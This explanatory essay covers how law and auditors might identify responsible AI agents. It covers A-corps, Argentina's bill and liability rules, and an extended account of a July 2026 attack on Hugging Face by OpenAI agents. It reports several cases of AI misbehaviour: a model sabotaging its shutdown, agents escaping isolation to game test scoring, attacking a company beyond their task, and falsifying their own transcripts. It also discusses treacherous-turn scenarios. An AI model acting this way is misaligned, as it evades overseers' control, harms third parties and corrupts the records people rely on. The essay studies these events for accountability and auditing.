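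Arbel and colleagues make a detailed case for this approach, beginning with an imagined incident in 2030. A user lets the AI model Claude speed up a slow home internet connection. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, which consult another company's model, send cheap open-source agents to probe nearby routers, and coordinate with the user's Alexa device. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defense contractor's access point. By then, the open-source agents no longer exist. A mapping service that took part says it only relayed data, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

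### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity an investigator might want to establish. One, thin identity, ties each act of an AI to a human who may have to answer for it, much as banks must know whose money they are moving. This doesn't require counting agents. If 17 copies of Claude work for one user, their acts can be traced to that user whether the copies are one agent or 17.

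Thick identity sorts AIs into lasting units, each with its own coherent goals, so that the law can reward and punish the AIs themselves. Arbel and colleagues think this is necessary because the humans involved may be bankrupt, abroad or dead. Even a careful user cannot check every decision an AI makes without losing the benefit of delegating the work. They compare the problem to that of a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. If the law could punish only Walmart, the employee would have no legal reason to refrain from killing, despite being the person best able to prevent it.

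Such penalties must depend on what the agents want, as the example of the twins Anna and Betty showed. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, they can exploit a law that always blames Anna by having Anna confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her own property before a court can seize it. The law should therefore treat the twins as two agents if they are indifferent to each other and as one if they cooperate, although the two cases differ only in what the twins want.

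There is little evidence about which pair of twins AIs resemble. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more when the prompt said that no other copy of the model existed. This might mean that the models treat their copies as themselves, like the cooperating twins. But the prompt also said that the model would never run again, which may have made the shutdown sound more final.

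### How an A-corp works

Goals are hard to observe, since two instances can behave alike while pursuing different ends. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It would work as follows:

1. A human registers the A-corp and discloses who owns it. A later change of ownership takes effect only when the parties record it publicly.
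2. The A-corp receives an identifying number and a pair of digital keys. The private key produces signatures, and anyone can check them with the public key, which a national registry stores.
3. The owner gives the private key to an AI manager, which can then spend the A-corp's money, make contracts and settle lawsuits in its name.
4. The manager issues tokens with narrower powers to other AIs. One copy might be able to inspect network settings, and another to spend up to $100.
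5. A bank or seller checks each AI's signature and powers before dealing with it. If the second copy tried to spend $150, the transaction would fail, like a card payment over the limit.
6. The law treats every act with a valid signature as the A-corp's own act. Without one, the A-corp has legally done nothing.

If a signed act causes harm, an investigator can trace the token to the manager's key, and then to the A-corp and its owners. The A-corp pays out of its own assets. Its owners normally lose only what they invested, although a court could pierce the corporate veil if they misused the A-corp, and an owner who ordered the harm would be directly liable. The A-corp could not avoid liability by arguing that a subagent acted outside its job, as an employer sometimes can with an employee, because the subagent has no separate existence in law.

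Suppose each vendor in the six-agent example runs its agent through its own A-corp. Agent 2 signs the $600,000 payment, so vendor 2's A-corp made the payment under all five tied partitions. But a signature shows only who acted, and Agent 1 learned of the fraud without signing anything. If its knowledge belongs to any A-corp, it belongs to vendor 1's. If a single A-corp ran both agents, a court could find that it both knew of the fraud and made the payment, depending on the court's attribution rule. The owners would have chosen between these results when they registered. A company that didn't want knowledge of fraud attributed to the A-corp that pays could put its screening agent and its paying agent in separate A-corps, just as an operator in Audita chooses how many keys to issue.

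### Whether registered units would match agents

Disclosure of ownership would provide thin identity for signed acts. Arbel and colleagues argue that thick identity would also emerge, without anyone having to find out how many AIs an A-corp contains or what they want:

1. AIs need resources to achieve their goals, above all compute, the computing power they run on.
2. They will hold and use these resources through A-corps, whose property the courts can seize.
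3. An AI that controls an A-corp will share broad control only with AIs that it is confident share its goals.
4. A-corps that share control with the wrong AIs will lose their resources and fail.
5. The surviving A-corps will therefore have coherent goals, and penalties on them will deter the AIs in control.

AIs need resources such as compute to run, but a penalty can deter an AI only if its goals depend on having resources when the penalty arrives. The agents in the 2030 story finished their work in 20 minutes, and the FBI came three months later. An agent that aimed only to finish that job would have had nothing to lose. The threat of a penalty might have led its manager to supervise it more closely, but only if the manager had longer-term plans of its own.

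Whether AIs hold their resources through A-corps depends on the law. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration would not be enough. A pedestrian cannot check the credentials of an AI driving a car toward them. Some AIs will present false credentials, and some sellers will prefer not to check. Arbel and colleagues would therefore eventually require AIs to use A-corps for significant public dealings, and require businesses to check the AIs' credentials. A business that did not check might share liability for harm the AI caused.

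Even then, the human owner could withdraw the A-corp's assets or close it down. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that an owner might let productive AIs spend some of the assets on their own goals, as a kind of salary. If the owner instead emptied the account every week, a fine would cost the AIs very little.

Unsigned acts are a bigger gap. A bank can refuse a transfer that lacks a signature, but an AI can delete a database or break into a network without signing anything. Investigators would have to trace such acts from other evidence. Agents in a July 2026 attack gave themselves names, but such names are poor evidence of who should answer for them. Arbel and colleagues reply that an AI outside the system would struggle to buy compute, because sellers would prefer customers they could sue. That would not stop an AI that steals compute, or one that does its registered work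 honestly but also causes harm through unsigned acts.

The claim about shared control assumes that AIs can recognize one another's goals. Arbel and colleagues imagine two copies of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the key, it might let the other copy research taxis to the airport, then give it more powers as trust grows. Even copies with identical instructions may be rivals if each wants to be the one that helps the user, but they can trust each other if each wants the user to get help from either of them.

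An A-corp may also give limited powers to AIs with different goals, as companies hire clerks who do not share the founders' ambitions. At best, the A-corp's goals would then match those of its managers. That may be enough for deterrence, since the managers decide what precautions to take, but an auditor could not assume that everything inside an A-corp is one agent. Even agents running on the same model can diverge. In the AI consultancy that Shen and colleagues built, some refused to take part, and others worked around them.

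Selection removes a badly organized A-corp only after something has gone wrong. If an A-corp with $100,000 in assets causes a loss of $10 million, it can pay only 1% of the loss before it disappears. Arbel and colleagues list catastrophic one-off harms among the important objections to their proposal but do not answer that objection separately. Lawmakers could require A-corps to hold more capital or buy insurance. Selection also favors whatever keeps an A-corp solvent, so one that hides its frauds well may outlast an honest competitor.

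Even if all the argument's premises are true, they imply only that rival agents will not share control of a surviving A-corp. One agent could still control several A-corps. Suppose a group of AIs with the same goals controls $1 million. If it keeps the money in one A-corp, a $600,000 judgment costs it $600,000. If it divides the money equally among ten A-corps and only one is liable, it loses $100,000, and the victim does not recover the other $500,000. Like the cooperating twins, the group could give its riskiest work to an A-corp it can afford to lose. Selection would not eliminate this arrangement and might favor it.

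Arbel and colleagues reply that registration fees, capital requirements and the inconvenience of running many A-corps would discourage AIs from multiplying them. They note that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But ten A-corps are enough in the example, and many companies have more than ten subsidiaries. If one person owned all ten, the ownership register would show it. It would reveal much less if the ten had unrelated owners but were run by copies of the same model with the same goals. To treat the ten as one agent, a court would have to show that the goals were shared, which is another form of boundary detection.

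Arbel and colleagues expect competition to favor AIs whose goals concern their own A-corp, and suggest that developers could train whole A-corps instead of separate models. If either worked, registered units and agents would match more closely, but neither has been tested.

### Objections to companies run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues describe the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki as an advocate of banning algorithms from running businesses. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki argued that companies without human controllers would do best at crime and other antisocial activities. Legal identities would let algorithms trade without revealing that they were algorithms, and their companies could move to whichever country had the weakest rules.

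Arbel and colleagues reply that AIs are entering the economy anyway, and that it is better for them to have registered names and known owners. Governments could discourage A-corps from moving abroad by restricting unregistered AIs' access to American markets and compute. This reply depends on registration being compulsory, because under a voluntary scheme criminals would be the least likely to register, and LoPucki's objection would still apply.

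Arbel and colleagues argue that whether penalties work on AIs depends only on behavior. If an AI changes its plan when the plan becomes more costly, a fine can influence it, whatever it feels. This is their answer to the possible objection that penalties work on people because people have desires and fears, and that AIs have neither. They built an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal incentives. Such a simulation can show that models respond to penalties they have been told about, but it is weaker evidence that they would respond to the possibility of a lawsuit a year later.

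A-corps might also give a dangerous AI the resources it needs for a treacherous turn, in which it behaves well until it is strong enough to rebel. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can see and seize an A-corp's assets, that an AI with a good legal income has less to gain by rebelling, and that other A-corps would defend a legal order from which they profit. Seizure would do little against a treacherous turn, because the AI would wait until courts could not stop it. The other A-corps are a more promising safeguard, provided they do not all run on the same model and rebel together.

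Finally, successful A-corps could come to control much of the economy and leave humans with little power. Arbel and colleagues think the alternative may be no better, because a few AI companies could take the profits of automation instead. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, and voters could keep AIs out of critical sectors. But these measures require humans to keep their political power, which they might lose if A-corps controlled the economy. Human owners provide some protection because they can withdraw an A-corp's profits, but this also weakens the leverage over AIs that the case for thick identity depends on.

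### Argentina's automated companies

In Argentina, President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill on May 29, 2026, to replace a company law in force since 1972. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) describes the bill's "non-human corporation", which AI agents or robots would run, with or without human shareholders. Even the most autonomous kind would need a human representative to sign some documents and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation.

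The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that nobody might be liable for a company's decisions if no human was accountable for them. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. Milei replied that regulators would find it easier to control AIs in a defined legal category than unaccountable software.

In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib agreed with Milei's instinct but thought the bill left out what mattered most. The bill would have required an automated company to include "Automatizada" in its name and pay for harm its AI agents caused. But it provided no registry, keys or disclosure of owners, so a victim might be unable to find out which company's agents had acted.

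Milei's government later retreated from allowing companies without humans. Ybarra's *Senado* (2026) reported that Senate committee debate on the bill had stalled but resumed in August. On August 19, Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, said that someone would need to answer for automated companies, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). The bill had not become law by September 27, when ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) reported experts' fears that it would let AI cause harm with impunity.

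The new requirement may not guarantee that a human is ultimately responsible. iProfesional reported that a natural or legal person could take on the role, and a legal person can be another company. The requirement also does not help a victim who cannot tell which company's agents caused the harm.

### Rules that count companies instead of AIs

Other liability rules apply to the companies and people that develop, sell or use AI, who can be counted in the ordinary way. For example, under California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot defend themselves by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, as Srinivasan explains in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*. In the six-agent ring, no vendor could use that defense under any partition, but the law would not make any of them liable. Vendor 2 could still argue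 that it took reasonable care, or that vendor 1 was at fault for not having its agent pass on the warning.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply from December 9, 2026, covers software, including AI. Someone harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. Suppose a defect makes a records agent enter the wrong date, a scheduling agent then cancels an operation, and the patient's condition worsens. If the two agents are parts of one product, the patient could claim from the manufacturer of the product and the manufacturer of the defective part, and either could have to pay in full. A court would need to decide which product or part was defective, but not how many agents there were.

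The directive would not help the company in the six-agent example, because it compensates individuals for death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but not businesses for purely financial losses. Boundaries can also matter within the directive, because a manufacturer is liable for a defective component only if it was connected to the product under the manufacturer's control. It is unclear how this rule applies when an AI agent chooses another company's agent during a task.

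Srinivasan thinks this kind of choice exposes a general weakness in current law, which assumes one AI system with an identifiable developer and a human who authorized it to act. Suppose company X's agent passes a task to company Y's agent, which calls an agent from company Z, and their interaction causes harm. Courts applying product law would struggle to decide whether company X assembled a product from parts it never chose. Vicarious liability normally requires someone who authorized the work, but no human chose this combination of agents. A court could treat the three companies as joint wrongdoers, but a victim would have to show what each contributed, and most systems do not record what their agents pass to one another.

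Srinivasan adds that AB 316 does not specify which of the three companies loses the autonomy defense. But all three lose it under the wording Srinivasan quotes, since each developed an AI system involved in the harm. The law leaves open how they should divide the loss.

Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a record of every handoff between agents, including the instructions, the output and the developer of the agent that acted. Srinivasan also proposes a common standard that would let anyone verify which developer was behind each agent, and legislation specifying how several developers share liability. Legislators could make each developer liable for the full loss, divide the loss according to fault, or presume that the developer of the orchestrating agent is mainly responsible.

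That presumption would be simple to apply to a software team with one project manager, but the six-agent ring has no orchestrator. Holding each developer fully liable would protect the victim, but the developers would still have to divide the damages among themselves. Dividing them by fault could revive the dispute about boundaries if a developer's fault depended on whether its agent knew about the fraud. Legislators could avoid this by basing fault on each developer's own duties, such as a duty to make its agent pass on warnings.

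Work on identifiers for AI has progressed further than these liability rules. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving identifiers to instances of AI systems so that anyone dealing with an instance could look up information about it. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an initiative on standards for AI agents, with identity and authentication among its main research priorities. Srinivasan reports that NIST has also published a concept paper on adapting existing identity standards to multi-agent systems. Srinivasan believes a law is still needed to require developers to use such tools.

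Arbel and colleagues think identifiers like these might solve the problem of thin identity, but not that of thick identity. An auditor of the ring would have six reliable identifiers, each traceable to a vendor, but would still have the same five partitions. That may be enough for compensation, but the auditor could not tell from the identifiers whether penalizing agent 2 would deter agent 1.

### When a chain of responsibility has no end

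Even complete records and identifiers might not identify one responsible party. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, analyzes responsibility using promise theory, which treats cooperation as a network of promises between independent agents. Burgess derives a "Downstream Principle" from the theory's basic rule that an agent can make promises only about its own behavior. Under this principle, whoever receives something is responsible for accepting it. For example, if one person throws a ball to another, the catcher decides whether to catch it.

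Burgess applies the principle to the parts of an AI system. If a language model recommends a harmful command and the program around it carries the command out, that program is responsible, because it did not have to do so. The program's owner has ultimate responsibility for it, and the user has final responsibility for relying on the service at all. Burgess accepts that a careless operator may deserve more of the blame, and thinks a court will more often have to reach a compromise between several parties than find a single culprit. Burgess warns that with many AI agents, a chain of responsibility may have "no unique and logical end", because the reasoning may lack one agreed set of starting principles.

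This problem is more literal in a ring, where each of the six agents exchanges work with both its neighbors. Every agent is downstream of every other, so anyone following the chain returns to the start. Under the principle, responsibility for the payment is more definite, because agent 2 chose to release it. But it is hard to blame agent 2, which had no reason to check the account. The company that lost the $600,000 was also the user, so the principle makes the victim responsible for relying on the agents.

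The principle also does not determine which partition to use. Burgess counts any coherent embodiment of a process as an agent, which could describe agent 2, the pair (12) or the whole ring. Agent 2 is responsible for what it accepts from agent 1 if the two are separate, but if they are one agent, there is no handoff between them to judge.

A legislature could still require the registered owner of the agent that released the payment to compensate the victim first, then allow that owner to recover money from anyone else at fault. The victim would not have to wait for the owners to settle their shares, but the owner who paid would have to cover the shares of any others who could not be found or could not pay.

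## Auditing without a settled list of agents: the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On July 21, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that the agents were its own. Hugging Face then knew whom to sue, but to find out what went wrong, investigators still had to work out how the agents had divided the work and which of them to count together.

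### The attack and the investigation

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes who worked with whom. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

On July 7, OpenAI began a large run of ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent has to break into a target program through one specified flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken in the specified way, so many agents had impossible tasks. Some of them looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal system.

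About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. Most of their joint projects were attempts to get a passing score without solving the task as instructed. On July 11, hundreds of agents targeted Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how ExploitGym's scoring worked. About 700 took part in the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when it started.

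Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Their main evidence was a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents often started their own subagents.

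METR warns that the analysis agents made errors it did not catch for some time and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. It could not rule out that the analysis agents lied. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models behind the attack, so if all instances of a model count as one agent, an agent that took part in the attack did most of the analysis.

OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR states that nothing removed was important to its conclusions, apart from cases it marks. The agreed scope left out OpenAI's safeguards, so the investigators examined hundreds of agents much more closely than they examined the people who launched them.

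The choice of transcripts affected what METR could find. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR suspected that most of the relevant activity was missing, and OpenAI checked and found that the set held only about 30% of it. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts of agents that had used the board, whether or not they looked suspicious. METR then picked 100 messages at random and traced 99 to an agent, and 93 of those to the exact action that sent them. It learned only on this visit that some agents had falsified entries in their transcripts. An audit that begins with the agents that look suspicious can miss those that gave orders or supplied information.

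### Seven kinds of candidate

METR calls each run of a model an agent, so its agents are the components of this AI organization. Its findings suggest several candidates for the responsible party:

| Candidate | Number | What the members share |
|---|---|---|
| A single agent | About 700 in the attack | One run, with its own context |
| A team with identical tasks | METR gives no total | The same target and flaw |
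| A working group under a coordinator | 11 leading coordinators of the attack | Assignments |
| All the attackers | 1 group of about 700 | Participation in the attack |
| All the board's users | 1 group of about 1,200 | A way to exchange messages |
| A model | 2 | The same training |
| The company | 1 | An operator |

Some of these groups are nested, since all the attackers used the board. Others overlap, because an agent could help others with the same task while also working for a coordinator, so the candidates don't form a partition. METR found them by reading messages, tracing them to their authors and having language models sort the messages by subject. It did not use boundary detection.

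Two of the agents show how hard it can be to decide where an agent ends. One, which called itself PHASEONE10841, set up the board on July 8. About ten hours later, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and handed over its research. The second agent, whose name also began with PHASEONE, called PHASEONE10841 its predecessor and went on to send hundreds of assignments to other agents. METR at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the projects, but learned on the third visit that it was part of a name.

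If the two count as separate individuals, one set up the board and prompted the search for Hugging Face credentials, while the other organized much of the earlier research and gave some assignments during the attack. If they count as one, that individual did all of this. The notes are a reason to count them as one, since Krakauer and colleagues define an individual by the information it carries from its past into its future. A reason to count them separately is that PHASEONE10841 kept running for a while after the handover, and each could make its own decisions.

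While it was active, the successor sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share fell from nearly 20% on July 9 to about 5% on July 11. Agents that received its assignments often passed work on to others. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to the successor. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to nearly half. Other agents led the attack itself and assigned participants to different parts of it.

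About 95% of the attackers ran on HPIM ("highly-persistent internal model"), an internal OpenAI research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI may simply have launched more HPIM agents, so these figures do not show that HPIM was more inclined to attack. The share of each model's board users that joined the attack is a better measure. It was roughly 62% for HPIM and 29% for Sol, based on the 1,074 HPIM transcripts and 122 Sol transcripts selected for contact with the board. Even this comparison is uncertain, because more of Sol's agents may have stopped running before the attack began.

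### Which findings depend on the grouping

Some of the most important findings are the same however the agents are grouped. OpenAI launched all the agents. On July 4, heavy activity by earlier agents caused an outage on the same kind of internal system. OpenAI opened a security investigation, replaced the system and approved new experiments on July 7. By the next day, agents were again using it to communicate.

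The attackers' knowledge of the rules also doesn't depend on how the agents are grouped. Every agent had instructions to use only the specified flaw, whereas only agent 1 in the six-agent ring knew about the fraud. Some agents even wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. An auditor can therefore show that the attackers had notice of the limit without pooling knowledge across agents. METR's searches found no agent that alerted a human, and only three to six that considered it.

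Other answers change:

| Question | Each agent separately | All board users as one | Each model as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many individuals attacked Hugging Face? | About 700 | 1 | 2 |
| Did PHASEONE10841 and its successor act as one individual? | No | Yes | Only if they ran on the same model |
| Does an agent that refused to join belong to an attacker? | No | Yes | Yes |

The last question concerns a real agent that suspected another agent of uploading malicious datasets to Hugging Face, called the uploads malicious activity and decided to stay out. Considered as a separate individual, it did nothing wrong in the attack. But if all the board's users are one individual, that individual carried out the attack and merely had doubts about it.

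A different agent, which used the name 38148C, vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it regarded the email as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). An agent called 38148c had found the credentials that the attackers used and, later, a first way into Hugging Face's systems. The names differ only in a capital letter and may well refer to the same agent. If so, the agent that objected to the email was also one of the main attackers.

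Arbel and colleagues would group agents by their goals, but the evidence about goals is mixed. METR's analysis agents examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. They classified 97 as interested in how the test was scored, which could help an agent with its own task, and only 21 as motivated by helping others. Yet some agents, hoping to get results that might help the rest, ran experiments likely to ruin their own chance of passing. In other cases, agents acting as recruiters had to press reluctant volunteers. One agent proposed a kind of risky experiment, then canceled its own because the danger to its task was too great. Penalizing a single agent might deter it if it protects its own score, but is less likely to if it sacrifices its score for the group.

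Different groupings also suggest different repairs. An auditor who counts models would ask how HPIM's training had gone wrong, while one who treats the board's users as a unit would examine the channel that let them communicate. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated HPIM and barred even its own researchers from using it. This dealt with the model behind about 95% of the attackers, but not with GPT-5.6 Sol. Closing the channel would affect both models. These repairs are compatible, so OpenAI did not need to settle the number of agents before making them.

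### Self-chosen names and false entries

The agents on the board chose their own names. At first, METR was unsure whether each name referred to one agent, and it became more confident once it could match nearly all the messages to transcripts. On July 13, an agent admitted that it had posted under another agent's name by mistake and set off an action it had not intended.

Some agents then started signing their messages with cryptographic keys. By the end of that day, 19 had posted public keys and sent a total of 429 signed messages. As in Audita, a valid signature doesn't show which run held the key. METR also found an agent that acted on a signed message apparently without checking the signature.

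About 7% of the transcripts, at least 96, contained entries that the agents had falsified. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, and it found no agent that had managed to rewrite earlier entries. It could not rule out subtler falsification that its searches missed.

Lost memory makes the records harder to interpret too. System resets sometimes erased an agent's recent activity from both its transcript and its memory, but not the messages it had posted. After one reset, an agent wrote that it could see messages it did not remember sending. An auditor therefore can't assume that an agent still knows everything it once learned.

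### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California sued over the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants and reserves places for up to 100 more. It relies on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisances.

The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it had safeguards. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it obstructed the investigation by withholding details of these incidents.

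OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals.

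Most of the case does not depend on how anyone groups the agents. The complaint refers to "hundreds of individual autonomous AI agents", but its main allegations concern what OpenAI knew, promised and failed to supervise. The state also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from risky ones, and the judge could decide on either remedy without counting the agents.

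Civil penalties are different, because the state seeks up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The complaint refers to the defendants together as "OpenAI", but two liable defendants would owe twice as much as one. The total would also depend on what a court counted as a violation:

| One violation is | Violations | Maximum for one defendant | Maximum for two |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole attack | 1 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
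| Each of 80 losses of control | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Participation by each attacking agent | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| Use of the board by each agent | 1,200 | $3 million | $6 million |

These are illustrations, and a court need not use any of them. Since the state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, a court could count misleading statements, or the people they reached, instead of agents. The court would then not have to draw boundaries between agents. It would still need a reason to hold the Foundation liable for the conduct of a company it controls, as *Bestfoods* required for a parent and its subsidiary.

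### How often software names the right agent

Nobody could read all the transcripts of an incident this large, so auditors will rely on software to help find the agents at fault. Researchers call this task automated failure attribution. They often test it on Who&When, a 2025 collection of 184 logs from teams of agents that failed at a task. For each log, the software has to name the agent responsible and the step where the decisive error occurred. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) reports that human experts agreed on the correct answers over several rounds.

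*DeFA* (2026) tested one of the benchmark's original methods, in which a language model judges the log one step at a time. Across three models, the method named the correct agent in 41% to 47% of cases and the exact step in 22% to 27%. Step accuracy rose to about 60% when the researchers accepted any answer within three steps of the correct one. Special training can help, as *AgenTracer* found when it trained a small model on failures its developers had replayed or deliberately created. It reported that this model outperformed large general models by up to 18.18% on Who&When.

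Another approach is to let the agents vote on which of them was at fault. In one set of 102 cases in *POIROT* (2026), accuracy ranged from 33% to 67%, depending on the setup. In one condition, the voters herded toward the same answer. METR's analysis agents could have had a similar problem, because many copies of one model may make the same mistake, which would make their agreement weak evidence.

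A newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, has firmer answers. It contains 12,326 failed runs, which its developers made by replaying the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error. *ReCast* (2026) explains that they kept a case only if the error turned success into failure, so they knew what had caused the failure without relying on experts' readings of a log. But each case therefore has an agent known to be at fault because the developers planted its error. The Hugging Face attack had no planted error, and hundreds of agents contributed to it.

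Scores for naming the right agent can also be misleading. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that software can name the right agent but pick the wrong step, since an agent may act many times. The score also depends on how one counts agents. Suppose a method names the agent at fault in 45% of cases and that agent's closest partner in another 20%. If the two count as one individual, accuracy rises to 65%, although the software's answers are the same. If the whole team counts as one individual, accuracy is 100%. At their current accuracy, these methods can suggest where an auditor should look first, but their answers are weak evidence of blame.

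### An audit procedure

An auditor who has no settled list of agents can still proceed as follows:

1. Log events at the finest level available, where the agents cannot alter the records.
2. Record which messages and files influenced an agent, as well as who wrote them.
3. Fix the method for grouping agents before looking at the results.
4. Report how the conclusions vary with the partition.
5. Test important causal claims by replaying events with something changed.

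An auditor can group detailed records later but cannot recover details that were never logged. If a log shows only that a payments team approved a transfer, the auditor cannot tell from it which member did so. The operator should therefore log each message, reading and tool call with its exact time and an identifier that the agent did not choose. That way, nobody has to decide in advance which runs make up an agent.

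Auditors may need exact times to tell whether a veto came before the action it was meant to stop. The transcripts METR received had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent had seen a clock. In a test on about 139,000 known times, the typical error was 12 seconds, one estimate in ten was off by about a minute or more, and the worst was off by about nine hours. Such estimates are usually good enough for a history of the attack. But one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a plan before it went ahead, so an error of a minute could reverse the apparent order of a veto and the action.

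Records of authorship alone can understate a coordinator's role. They would show the assignments that PHASEONE10841's successor wrote, but not how far other agents passed them on. METR measured influence directly, using software that scored each reading of a message from 1 to 5 by how much the message changed what the reader did. This is impossible if an operator logs only what agents write, because those logs can't distinguish a message that nobody read from one that redirected a hundred agents.

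Agents can also influence one another through files, without exchanging messages. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes an experiment in which coding agents tried to fix a series of bugs. They fixed 58.9% when they started from a correct version of the code, but only 36.5% when they inherited the code left by earlier work. An auditor who read only the last agent's reasoning might blame that agent for damage that was already there.

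Fixing the method and its settings beforehand prevents an auditor from choosing whichever ones give the preferred culprit. For example, METR squared its influence scores before adding them. Suppose two agents read one message, with scores of 5 and 4, and ten agents read another, with scores of 1 each. The first message gets 25 + 16 = 41 points and the second gets 10, but without squaring, the second would lead by 10 to 9. Either rule is reasonable, so an auditor who already knew who wrote the messages could pick the rule that incriminated a particular writer.

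Definitions can have as large an effect. With a narrow definition, METR found that at least 20% of the agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Looser definitions that also included some other kinds of interference with the scoring gave estimates of around 50%.

Nobody can anticipate every kind of incident. METR found the falsified entries only because it followed up an unexpected result, and a rigid plan might have missed them. Auditors can instead explore one part of the records freely, then use a fixed method to test what they find on another part. They can also decide in advance when to stop trying to answer a question. Before looking at any outcomes, Pakhomov and Nijkamp decided not to rank the causes of certain agent failures if too few categories remained. Too few remained, so they reported that their data could not answer the question.

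Even a method fixed in advance may return tied partitions, so the report should state which ones support each conclusion, though it need not list thousands of them. For the Hugging Face attack, an auditor could write that, however the agents are grouped, OpenAI launched them and every attacker's instructions excluded the attack. The auditor would add that PHASEONE10841 and its successor form one responsible party only if a handover of notes is enough to join two runs. A court or developer could then see which disagreements affect its decision and ignore the rest. Such a report is less satisfying than one that names a culprit, but it doesn't present a choice of method as a discovery about the agents.

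Replay is necessary because a transcript can show that an agent read a message before acting without showing that the message caused the act. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend restoring the system to a saved point, changing only the history the agent sees, and letting the system continue. If the agent joins an attack when a coordinator's message is present but not when it is absent, that is good evidence that the message caused it to join. Because language models behave partly at random, the auditor would normally have to repeat both versions many times.

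The restored system must also match the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. The restored runs departed from the original in nine of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed, because the saved copies left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that position as well, every run matched the original. Copies restored from the same state always matched one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. An auditor should therefore first replay the events with nothing changed and check the result against the original. The researchers used a fixed program instead of a language model, so the test doesn't measure how often real agents would diverge.

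An auditor can also use replay to test a boundary between agents. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe work by Chen and colleagues, who presented models with identical false claims but changed the apparent source. Models explicitly corrected a claim more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points, when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or a stored memory instead of the model's own reasoning. An auditor could present the notes from PHASEONE10841 to its successor as either the successor's own earlier work or a stranger's. If the successor responded to the notes the same way under both labels, the case for treating the two runs as one individual would be stronger, though other evidence could still outweigh it.

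As the three-approver example showed, an auditor needs to consider removing groups of agents as well as single agents. If one of the attack's 11 leading coordinators had been missing, another might have taken over. Those 11 agents can form 2,047 groups, so the auditor would have to choose a few to remove, such as all the coordinators or all the agents on one team.

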